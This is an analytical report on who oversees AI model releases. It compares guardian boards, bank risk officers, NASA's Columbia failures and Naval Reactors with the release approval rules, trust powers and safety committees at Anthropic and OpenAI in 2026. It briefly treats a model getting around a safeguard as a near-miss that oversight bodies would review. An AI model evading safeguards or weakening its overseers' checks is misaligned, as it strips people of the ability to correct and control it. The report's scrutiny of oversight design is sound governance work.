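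In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew the licence of the business that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the brand's values. Counter-boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor got involved, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth, and that Unilever's chief executive resigned.

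The directors' attempt to end the sales led Unilever to overrule them in 2022 and let the Israeli company keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories under Israeli control. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025.

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out its investors, and that the company may have become less safe afterwards because several of its most safety-minded researchers, including Murati and Sutskever, left. They expect Anthropic to avoid such a crisis because a large enough majority of its shareholders can abolish its trust. They call this power a "kill switch" and think other companies should copy it.

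### How much can two cases prove?

By Fried and Reiter's count, these are the only two companies that have ever had guardians fully protected from investors, and both had a crisis. That makes the pattern more worrying than if they had picked two failures from a long list of successes. But two is still a very small number. If every such arrangement had only an even chance of ending in a crisis, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both did.

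The count also leaves out how long the arrangements lasted. Ben & Jerry's had its guardians for 21 years before the crisis. An arrangement that works for two decades and then fails badly may be worth having, depending on what it prevented in the meantime. The two sides settled their earlier conflicts privately, so outsiders can't tell what this one prevented.

The definition also matters a lot. In Denmark, charitable foundations whose boards largely choose their own members control several big companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, and some have done so for generations. Fried and Reiter could fairly answer that these foundations own a large part of the business and lose money when it does badly. If so, the trouble may come from guardians having no stake at all, which is what makes them independent in the sense that bank regulators recommend.

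The harm in each case is hard to measure. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 when it tried and failed to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business for £50 billion, so the dispute over ice cream can't account for all of the losses or for the chief executive's departure. OpenAI's investors had a frightening weekend, but Ortutay and O'Brien report that the company was worth $852 billion by May 2026, so those who held on did extremely well.

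It is even harder to tell whether the firing made OpenAI less safe. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control far more capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. This fits Fried and Reiter's account. But Leike complained about resources that management had promised and not delivered, and management might have failed to deliver them even without the firing. Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. To blame the directors for these departures, one would have to know what Altman would have done if they had never challenged him.

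The two disputes were also very different. The directors of Ben & Jerry's were fighting its parent company, Unilever, over where to sell ice cream, and no founder was running the business. They knew all the relevant facts and disagreed with Unilever about values, whereas OpenAI's directors thought they were not getting the facts. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other.

This matters most for the kill switch, which lets shareholders abolish the guardians. Guardians who can be abolished will think harder before starting a fight they might lose, which is probably good in a dispute over ice cream. But when the dispute is over a dangerous AI model, the guardians are most needed when stopping a release would cost shareholders billions, which is also when shareholders have the strongest reason to abolish them. Fried and Reiter focus mainly on companies and their investors,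 and the switch gives no say to the outsiders whom a catastrophe would mostly harm.

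## Whether independent risk officers reduce risk

Boards rarely fire founders, and they should rarely need to if the company has good risk oversight. Risk officers do most of that oversight by questioning ordinary decisions before they lead to crises. If these officers make little difference, critics of relying on founders for oversight have no much better alternative to propose within the company.

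Banks provide the best evidence. Nearly all large American banks have had a chief risk officer for almost twenty years, and their public filings often record the officer's rank, pay and reporting line.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009 on six measures. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board committee responsible for risk: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

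The index measures an officer's importance better than it measures independence. A highly paid officer whom the chief executive could fire at any time would still score well.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's tail risk as the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year, about 12 or 13 days. Banks with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the two crisis years that followed. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on risk management, a fairly ordinary gap between two banks, had about 11% lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits.

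The pattern held over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, when the same gap in scores went with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on its worst days, so a stronger risk function would reduce that to between 4.1% and 4.4%, which is useful but offers little protection against disaster.

These banks had higher shareholder returns only during the crisis, so a chief executive who listened mainly to investors would have had little reason to strengthen risk management beforehand.

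Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, come closer to testing independence, because they recorded whom the risk officer reported to at 85 American banks. Shares in these banks lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for other differences, they found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had share returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower.

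These very large effects are what a supporter of independent oversight would predict. But only seven of the banks had an officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result a great deal.

In the same study, independent oversight was not always associated with better performance. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some tests they did worse. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no clear difference. Banks with a separate risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often, and the study estimated that it took six or seven meetings a year to make up the difference.

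### Do cautious banks simply choose strong risk officers?

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, even if the officer has no effect on its risk-taking. Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid way to rule this out. Ellul and Yerramilli tried harder to rule it out, but one of their findings adds to the concern.

One study examined what banks did after Russia's 1998 debt crisis, which caused heavy losses at many of them. The worst-hit banks had weaker risk management than others over the next decade and did not catch up. If banks matched their controls to their risks, these banks would have strengthened their risk management most. Banks instead seem to have fairly fixed attitudes to risk, which shape both the risks they take and the officers they appoint.

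Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with this partly by following each bank over time, so that a permanently cautious bank was compared only with itself. Tail risk still fell after a bank's risk management became stronger. But a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. They therefore predicted the later strength of each bank's risk management from the average change at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, which should not reflect that bank's own appetite for risk. The predicted strength was still associated with lower tail risk.

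The test is clever, but banks of similar size face similar markets and regulators, so they may have become more cautious at the same time for other reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' attitudes cannot explain the whole result.

Even if risk officers help, the banks that most need a strong one seem least likely to choose one. Among the banks with data on their chief executives, those with longer-serving chief executives had weaker risk management, and a founder with secure control may serve for decades.

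### When the law requires a risk officer

Requiring companies to appoint risk officers might solve this problem, and the United States has tried it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich used the law as a natural experiment in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, since the banks that had to change had not chosen to.

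They compared these banks with others that already met the requirements, and separately with banks just too small for the rule on committees to apply to them. They ran 120 versions of the analysis on data from 2005 to 2018. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14% and did not change significantly in the other 83%. They concluded that the requirement had no effect on risk.

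This is probably the strongest evidence against risk officers, but it has gaps. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for the second comparison to cover chief risk officers. The years after the law were also fairly calm, so there was little chance to see whether the new officers would prevent a catastrophe. And although the law required banks to create the post, a bank could appoint someone whose advice it was free to ignore.

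Two explanations could reconcile the results. One is that strong risk officers reduce risk, but reluctant banks appoint weak ones. The other is that risk officers do very little, and a strong one is just a sign of a cautious bank. The first seems somewhat more likely because the effect persisted when Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same bank over time, but the evidence is inconclusive. Either way, a law that only requires AI companies to name a risk officer would probably achieve little.

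Another study suggests that risk officers can increase risk. The sociologist Kim Pernell and her colleagues examined the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer held substantially more of the riskiest derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a loan. They did not hold more of the safer ones, according to the University of Toronto.

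Pernell thinks risk managers lost influence in the prosperous 1990s and won it back by promising to raise profits. Many then saw their job as getting the highest return for a given level of risk, and derivatives seemed a good way to do it. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, an abstract of the same study, Dobbin (2017) adds a moral licensing argument. Dobbin argues that appointing a risk officer made other managers feel somebody else was dealing with risk, so they policed themselves less.

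The evidence for moral licensing in individuals is weak, so the first explanation is more convincing. Another possible explanation is that banks planning to trade more derivatives hired risk officers to help them do it. Many Canadian banks also had risk officers but got into much less trouble, which Pernell calls a puzzle. Still, an officer's aims matter as well as their independence. An AI company could give its risk officer every formal protection and still describe the job as helping products launch faster.

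### How risk officers lose arguments

Anette Mikes spent years interviewing staff at seven banks to find out what happens when a risk officer says no, which statistics about rank and pay cannot show. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) describes a dispute at one of the banks, which she calls Fraser Bank.

Fraser's risk team calculated how much capital each unit of the bank needed as a cushion against losses. A unit that needs more capital looks less profitable, which can affect its managers' pay. The team thought some units had become riskier than their past losses suggested, and proposed a new method that assigned them more capital. The fastest-growing unit, which also made the largest profit, rejected its new figure.

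The argument lasted two years and became personal. The unit's experts attacked the method as unusual and accused the head of the risk team of pursuing a vendetta. The head had promoted the method at industry conferences as innovative and was astonished not to win the argument inside the bank. The whole risk team eventually left the bank.

A new group risk director then hired a replacement from the unit that had won. A committee that included the most powerful units agreed on a method close to the industry average, which raised every unit's capital somewhat but did not radically change any unit's share. Mikes does not consider this a complete defeat, because the new team gained a lasting say in how the bank measured performance. But to get it, the team settled for less capital than it wanted from the unit that had caused the most concern.

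The team's distance from the business may have been part of the problem. Mikes found that risk officers who relied on elaborate measurements were better at building a separate, expert department. Those who were more sceptical of numbers kept the boundary between themselves and the business vague and used their experience and judgement to influence decisions. They were in some ways more effective, although they had less of the independence that regulators look for.

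Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013), in *How experts gain influence*, found a similar difference between two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo, whose risk groups had equal formal influence. At Saxon, risk managers looked for important problems outside their own specialty and built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, that managers could understand and had helped to shape. At Anglo, few people outside the risk group's own area noticed its work. Their longer study, *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), examines both risk managers' tools and their personal connections with decision-makers, and gives the tools a central role.

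An officer who keeps a distance from an AI company's researchers may lose influence as well as information. Protecting the officer's job and pay should make working closely with the researchers safer, though the officer may still come to share their view of the risks.

### HBOS

A risk officer's warning may achieve little if the business can remove the officer, as happened at the British bank HBOS. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, told the board in 2004 that the bank's sales culture had outgrown its controls. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him later that year, citing a reorganisation. HBOS then gave the top risk job to a sales executive with no background in risk management.

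Moore complained, and the regulator wanted an independent review. HBOS commissioned it from KPMG, already the bank's auditor, which rejected his allegations. In 2008 HBOS nearly collapsed and needed a takeover and a government bailout.

A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that risk staff at HBOS had lower status than the business divisions. It said that successive risk directors lacked experience in risk and knew their best chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank. The commission later wrote that the three lines model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" across the industry.

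Moore had warned mainly about sales to ordinary customers, while most of the losses came from lending to companies, so HBOS might have failed even if it had listened to him. But after replacing him with a salesperson, the bank was unlikely to hear about its other problems either. The Basel guidance on dismissing a chief risk officer addresses cases like this.

### Columbia

NASA was deeply devoted to its mission, and its astronauts' lives depended on safety. On January 16, 2003, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank shortly after launch and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing all seven people on board. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

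NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on most flights and the shuttles had always come back. In October 2002 a large piece had hit another shuttle's booster. Managers asked for a study but did not classify the event as an anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before flying again. They then let the study's deadline slip until after Columbia was due to land.

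NASA's shuttle managers were under pressure to finish a major section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters had sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date. The manager who chaired the team overseeing Columbia's flight was also due to help prepare the next launch. This was dual-hatting, although nobody seems to have thought of it that way. If she had treated the foam strike as serious, the next launch would have been late, which might have delayed the station.

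Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not obtain them. Safety staff attended the meetings but hardly spoke.

The investigators traced this silence largely to money and expertise. The safety offices depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not carry out their own detailed analyses. They could approve the programme's work or argue against people who almost always knew more. One safety manager represented the shuttle programme, the space centre and NASA headquarters at the same time, which the investigators saw as both a conflict of interest and a lack of backup.

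After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters but gave it no direct authority over the safety staff who worked on the shuttle, and the shuttle programme still funded those staff.

The investigators therefore wanted a stronger body, an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could grant exceptions to the requirements. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Control over exceptions mattered because NASA had granted more than 3,000 of them for parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and more than a third of those had gone ten years without review.

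NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who still answered to the agency's head, Michael Griffin. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both advised against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off from part of the tank. Griffin overruled them, and Discovery returned safely. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

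This was an improvement on 2003, since the officials objected openly and Griffin knew what risk he was accepting. But the officials still could not stop the launch, and one safe return is only weak evidence that he was right.

### Was Rickover a founder or an overseer?

The investigators contrasted NASA with Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. By 2003 its reactors had run for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. It did not relax its technical requirements for managers who had to meet costs and deadlines. Its leaders asked for dissenting opinions, and if nobody disagreed, managers had to examine the proposal critically themselves. It had also given thousands of its people a course on the Challenger disaster.

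Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built Naval Reactors from the late 1940s and ran it until 1982, is one of the best examples for supporters of founder control. He understood the technology, cared intensely about safety, personally interviewed the officers who would run his reactors, and had enough power to stop almost anything. He was also responsible both for developing the reactors and for judging whether they were safe, which bank regulators would consider an extreme case of dual-hatting.

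To the rest of the Navy, Rickover was much closer to an independent technical authority than to a founder running a business. He did not command the submarines, and an admiral who wanted a ship at sea could not overrule him about its reactor. He also owned no shares that would gain value if a submarine sailed on time. He held a second post in the civilian agency for atomic energy, and his allies in Congress protected him when the Navy tried to end his career. Outside experts on reactor safety also reviewed his designs.

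Rickover also stayed too long. In 1981, when he was 81, he took charge of a test on the new submarine La Jolla, and the crew briefly lost control of its depth. According to later accounts, much of the blame was his. The government forced him to retire a few months later. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from a shipbuilder, which had given him a conflict of interest in judging contractors.

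Rickover's organisation survived his departure. In February 1982 President Reagan signed an order that kept its powers and gave each future director an eight-year term, and Congress later put the arrangement into law. Rickover deserves a lot of the credit, because he had trained people and set up procedures that could work without him. For example, he had placed his own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, where they reported directly to him instead of to the local managers. But the government introduced the fixed term after he left, and he had never accepted one himself.

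Rickover is therefore better evidence for founders who build strong checks than for founders who act as the check. The comparison also favors AI founders, because his conditions were easier than theirs. Reactor designs change slowly, Naval Reactors had decades of operating experience to learn from, and Rickover had no competitor trying to sell the Navy a reactor with fewer precautions.

### Risk officers at AI companies

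Researchers could not repeat the bank studies with AI companies. Ellul and Yerramilli had daily share prices for 72 banks, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would not show up in their share prices.

Waiting for results would not help much either. Suppose six companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and good risk officers would halve it. The chance that all six avoid a catastrophe for ten years is 0.99^60, or about 55%, without the officers and 0.995^60, or about 74%, with them. Ten years without a catastrophe would be more likely than not in both cases, so it would be weak evidence of whether the officers had worked, even though they would have been extremely valuable.

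Assessing a risk officer at an AI company would require looking at smaller events, such as a model getting around a safeguard without causing harm. NASA had many near misses and treated them as evidence of safety. An AI company could avoid that mistake by letting the officer decide what counts as a serious incident and which incidents the researchers must explain before the next release. The officer, rather than the research team, could also approve any exceptions to the company's safety policy.

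The officer should also be willing to discuss dangers that nobody can measure. Shortly before the financial crisis, the chief risk officer at one bank that Mikes studied told the board in detail about expected losses on familiar kinds of loans, but he thought it was up to the board and the chief executive to consider what would happen if the world changed dramatically. At an AI company, an officer who reported only on risks with a reliable test might leave out most of what could cause a catastrophe.

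An independent risk officer at an AI company needs researchers and computing power as well as a protected salary, so independence costs more there than at a bank. Without researchers and computing power, the officer would be commenting on tests that other people had designed, as NASA's safety staff did. An officer who keeps losing arguments may also leave, as Fraser Bank's risk team and several of OpenAI's safety researchers did. Mikes could find out what happened at Fraser because the bank gave her access. An AI company could let a departing risk officer tell the board, and preferably a regulator, why they are leaving.

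## Who can stop a release at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Dario Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic had held back individual models before, including Claude Mythos Preview, but this pause is much broader. It also goes further than Mowshowitz expected a month earlier, when he concluded from the company's filing that it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

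The pause applies to general release. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development itself is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be safe. He presents the company's recent steps as voluntary, so its leaders can presumably also end the pause.

Anthropic's founders can stop a release, but it is much less clear who could stop a release the founders wanted. On the day of the share sale, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who "actually gets to say no" when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission.

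### How Anthropic approves a model

The procedure is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

Suppose Anthropic tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results are ambiguous. The company's own experts assess the danger and draft a Risk Report, which covers what the models can do, how good the safeguards are and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model.

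After Anthropic's executives approve the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the staff's criticisms. Including the criticisms is useful because directors can see whether the executives dismissed a serious one. But the directors and trustees learn of the decision only after the executives make it. The policy sets no waiting period, so the model could already be on sale when they read the report.

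Many releases will also fall between Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If a new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis of it with the release. The officer still approves the relevant release decisions, but the detailed steps for gathering criticism and informing the board apply to the periodic reports, not to these shorter analyses.

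Besides approving models, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources and handles reports of violations. In a bank, several people would share these jobs. NASA's safety staff failed partly because they lacked the means to do their own analyses, so a strong officer could make good use of the power over resources.

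Anthropic's policy does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer and requires only "a designated member of staff". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post until Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in 2024. Kaplan also runs research, which the policy does not prohibit. The policy does not say who appoints the officer, who sets the officer's pay or who must agree to a dismissal. The Basel Committee wants a bank's board to control all three for the bank's chief risk officer.

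There is also no rule for what happens if Amodei and the officer disagree. A co-founder like Kaplan may be better placed in such a dispute than a hired risk officer, because he has a vote in the company that holds the founders' controlling share and Amodei could not easily push him aside. Kaplan is therefore fairly independent of Amodei, though not of the research he leads.

### When the board and the trust must approve

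The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

Suppose a terrorist group would use whichever AI model helped it most. With the models that competitors already sell, it has a 0.9% chance of making a working weapon, and with Anthropic's new model it would have a 1% chance. If Amodei and the officer conclude that 1% is acceptable, they can approve the release themselves. If they think 1% is too high but want to release the model because it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

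A second check is sensible here because founders may too easily believe that their competitors would do the same damage anyway. If Anthropic uses this argument when it thinks the industry's overall risk is high, it must also explain how its models compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

But the executives choose which argument to make. If they judge the absolute risk to be low, they keep the decision, so the independent bodies vote only after the executives have more or less admitted that the model is dangerous. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks, and at least 200 employees see the full report. An obviously false claim would therefore be hard to hide, though an honest but overconfident one would be much harder to catch.

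### Outside reviewers

Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress in a way likely to speed it up further.

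A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not trigger this review unless it also crosses the research threshold. So the ambiguous test results in the example would not require Anthropic to call in anyone from outside.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has already triggered the rule. On November 10, it announced that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. But in a document dated the day before, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns where the company's research is heading and the second a single model. But the review rule applies to models, so Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold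 and still has no model that requires a review, and the officer interprets the policy.

The same problem affects Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, Anthropic says it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is under control. It will rarely have such evidence with OpenAI so close behind or ahead, and it judges for itself whether it has a lead.

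The trust can get around the narrow triggers because, since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report. It must also approve the reviewers. This is probably the trustees' most useful power, because they can use it without waiting for the executives to admit anything. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. These rules are much clearer than anything in the White House Accord.

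The outside reviewers cannot block a release, and their comments may come late. Anthropic gives them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. If both use all the time allowed, the comments appear 37 days after the directors receive the report. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust review the report, which would help a lot.

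METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outside review can add. METR, a research group that tests AI models, received a private version of the August report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected the findings.

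An overseer needs to hear this kind of disagreement. But METR published its review on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15, which was too late to affect what Anthropic did with those models in the summer. The review could still inform later decisions.

Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They should notice problems earlier than people who read a finished report. But access does not by itself let them stop a release, and they will probably face some of the same social pressure as the staff they work with.

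### How staff can report the officer

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken its policy can report this anonymously or by name. The officer normally receives these reports. Because a report may concern the officer, Anthropic also gives staff other recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

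Anthropic must promptly investigate an employee's report and protect the employee from retaliation. It updates the board quarterly on these reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. In March 2026, Anthropic published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from criticising its safety. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements contained a clause that was much harsher on former employees.

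These protections are good, and probably better than those at most of the companies in the bank studies. But the special rule covers only the officer. An employee who thought Amodei had broken the policy could go to the officer or to another executive, who might well work under Amodei. Anthropic could easily extend the rule to cover him.

A bigger limitation is that an officer can follow every step and still make a bad decision. An employee who disagrees with that decision then has no breach to report. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, but the check doesn't cover the quality of its decisions.

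In July, Anthropic cut the required audience for its unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It cited its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information, which is reasonable, but fewer employees can now object to what the full reports contain.

Amodei and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8. Several changes were minor, and one gave the trust its power to request reviews. But the trust has no formal veto over the policy, so the board could remove that power.

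### Who controls Anthropic after the share sale

Anthropic's board, like any company's, can overrule or replace the chief executive, so it can stop a release even if the policy doesn't give it that power. It therefore matters most who chooses the directors.

The trust can appoint and remove the directors it elects without asking the founders, and those directors are meant to be a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, describes the seven-seat board in early October, shortly before the share sale. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the right to fill the other four seats, one of which had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

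The empty seat left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere, depriving the trust's directors of their majority for months. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines over a release.

Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports, but only in some cases. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Before the share sale, the trust was entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To stop an ordinary release, however, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had appointed,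 or replace them.

The trustees may also lack the expertise to know when to act. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, though Stubbs is at least used to technical arguments and Bernanke has seen what happens when banks misjudge their risks.

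Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan's experience may be relevant because a drug company has to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell while its own scientists are eager to launch it. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require that committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board.

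The founders' special share carries 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect every director the trust does not choose, and issuing more shares cannot dilute it. The seven co-founders hold it through a jointly owned company. While all seven remain, four of them can decide how to vote. If a majority cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg. The share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, making it hard for a hostile investor to replace them all quickly.

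This structure protects a cautious founder from impatient investors, as Goshen and Hamdani's theory would recommend, but it protects a careless founder just as well. In the *Fortune* article *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This is a good test, but public shareholders could do little except sell their shares if a company failed it.

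### Who can overrule the trust?

The founders apparently cannot overrule the trust with their 50.1% alone, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing them to do so together with the employees. According to Anthropic, staff other than the co-founders receive a special class of share that has no financial value but lets them vote on certain limited matters.

This is a more demanding test than a founders' vote, and it keeps the decision away from outside investors. But it may offer little protection in a crisis. Anthropic's employees might side with a popular founder, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and could use their shares to do so by formal vote instead of threatening to resign. They also own ordinary shares that would probably lose value in a long dispute.

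Before the share sale, outsiders had even less information. They could find out who elected the company's directors, but not what it would take to dissolve the trust, which elected most of them. loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust without its consent, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

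### Is anyone at Anthropic an independent overseer?

Amodei and the officer easily meet the requirement for information and expertise, and they have the power to stop a release. Their motives may be excellent, but having built the model and owning shares in the company could bias their judgement. When the officer is a co-founder, the two signatories do not bring very different views.

The trustees are much closer to independent overseers. They have no financial interest in the company, and the founders don't employ them and apparently can't dismiss them without other people's votes. But the trustees depend heavily on the company's briefings, and they can act on most releases only through other people. The best improvement would be a modest rule that Anthropic must get approval from the board's safety committee for any release that the officer or an outside reviewer considers doubtful, whatever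 argument the executives use to justify it.

Anthropic does best on credibility to outsiders. It publishes the policy, the Risk Reports and the critical reviews, so outsiders can see much of how it reached a decision, though usually too late to object.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has given a committee of directors the explicit power to block a release. The committee was not very independent at first, because Altman helped oversee his own decisions and some members worked for him. The board created it in May 2024, about two weeks after Jan Leike resigned, and appointed four directors: Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness, who was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks.

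OpenAI changed this in September 2024, after the committee had spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes. Altman and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, served alongside D'Angelo and Seligman. The company said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied that OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns.

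When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation can also appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied before the change could go ahead, and they secured several promises about safety. OpenAI's safety and security committee would belong to the Foundation and could require safety measures, including halting an otherwise permissible release. When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits.

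OpenAI has a stronger check on releases than Anthropic. Its committee can stop a release for any safety reason, whether or not executives have relied on a particular argument. OpenAI also made these promises to public officials, so dropping them quietly would be harder than revising a company policy.

The committee is part of the Foundation, but most of its members have also sat on the corporation's board. When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not hold both positions, so the committee's other three members were directors of the company whose releases they might have to block. Altman was also a director of both bodies. Delaware required only one more Foundation director to stay off the corporation's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it.

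It is also hard to tell how the committee uses its power. Soon after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that it could request delays until certain safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra reveals little about the committee, because OpenAI credited the company's researchers with that decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether a committee that never uses its veto is working very well or failing to notice problems.

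### How a decision reaches the committee

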